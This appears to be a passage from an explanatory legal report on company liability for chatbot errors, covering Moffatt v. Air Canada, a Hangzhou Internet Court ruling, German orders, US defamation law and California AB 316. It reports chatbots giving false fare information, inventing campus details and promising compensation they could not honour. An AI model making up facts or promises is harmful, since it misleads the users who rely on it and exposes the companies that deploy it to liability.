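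In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada, the airline's chatbot had suggested to a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking, which the airline did not allow. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information*, reports that the tribunal found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him $650.88 in damages. This was a small claims tribunal, so its decision carries less weight than a court's.

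The Hangzhou Internet Court gave more weight to precautions. In *Can you sue AI for lying?*, Li (2026) describes a chatbot that invented details of a university campus and promised to pay compensation if it was wrong. The user sued, and the court dismissed the claim. In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai explains that the court treated the chatbot as a service, whose provider is liable only if it is at fault. This provider had warned users about the chatbot's limits and had safeguards against hallucination, and the user had not shown any harm.

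Safeguards may therefore protect a company more where liability depends on fault, as it did in the Hangzhou and Air Canada cases. The two German orders did not depend on fault, but they mainly required the companies to stop making the statements. None of these cases concerned a hospital or law firm whose own staff relied on a fabricated answer, so they are a limited guide to internal use.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no American court decision in a case like the clinic's as of June 2026. US law generally protects websites from liability for content that other people post, but Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* notes that courts distinguish hosting such content from helping to create it. Public figures who sue for libel must also prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored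 the truth. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) discusses the activist Robby Starbuck's attempt to prove this in a suit against Google.

Under a 2025 California law, AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that the company can still present evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable. A local test could therefore help either side, by showing that the company chose its model carefully or that it knew the false-answer rate and launched the system anyway.
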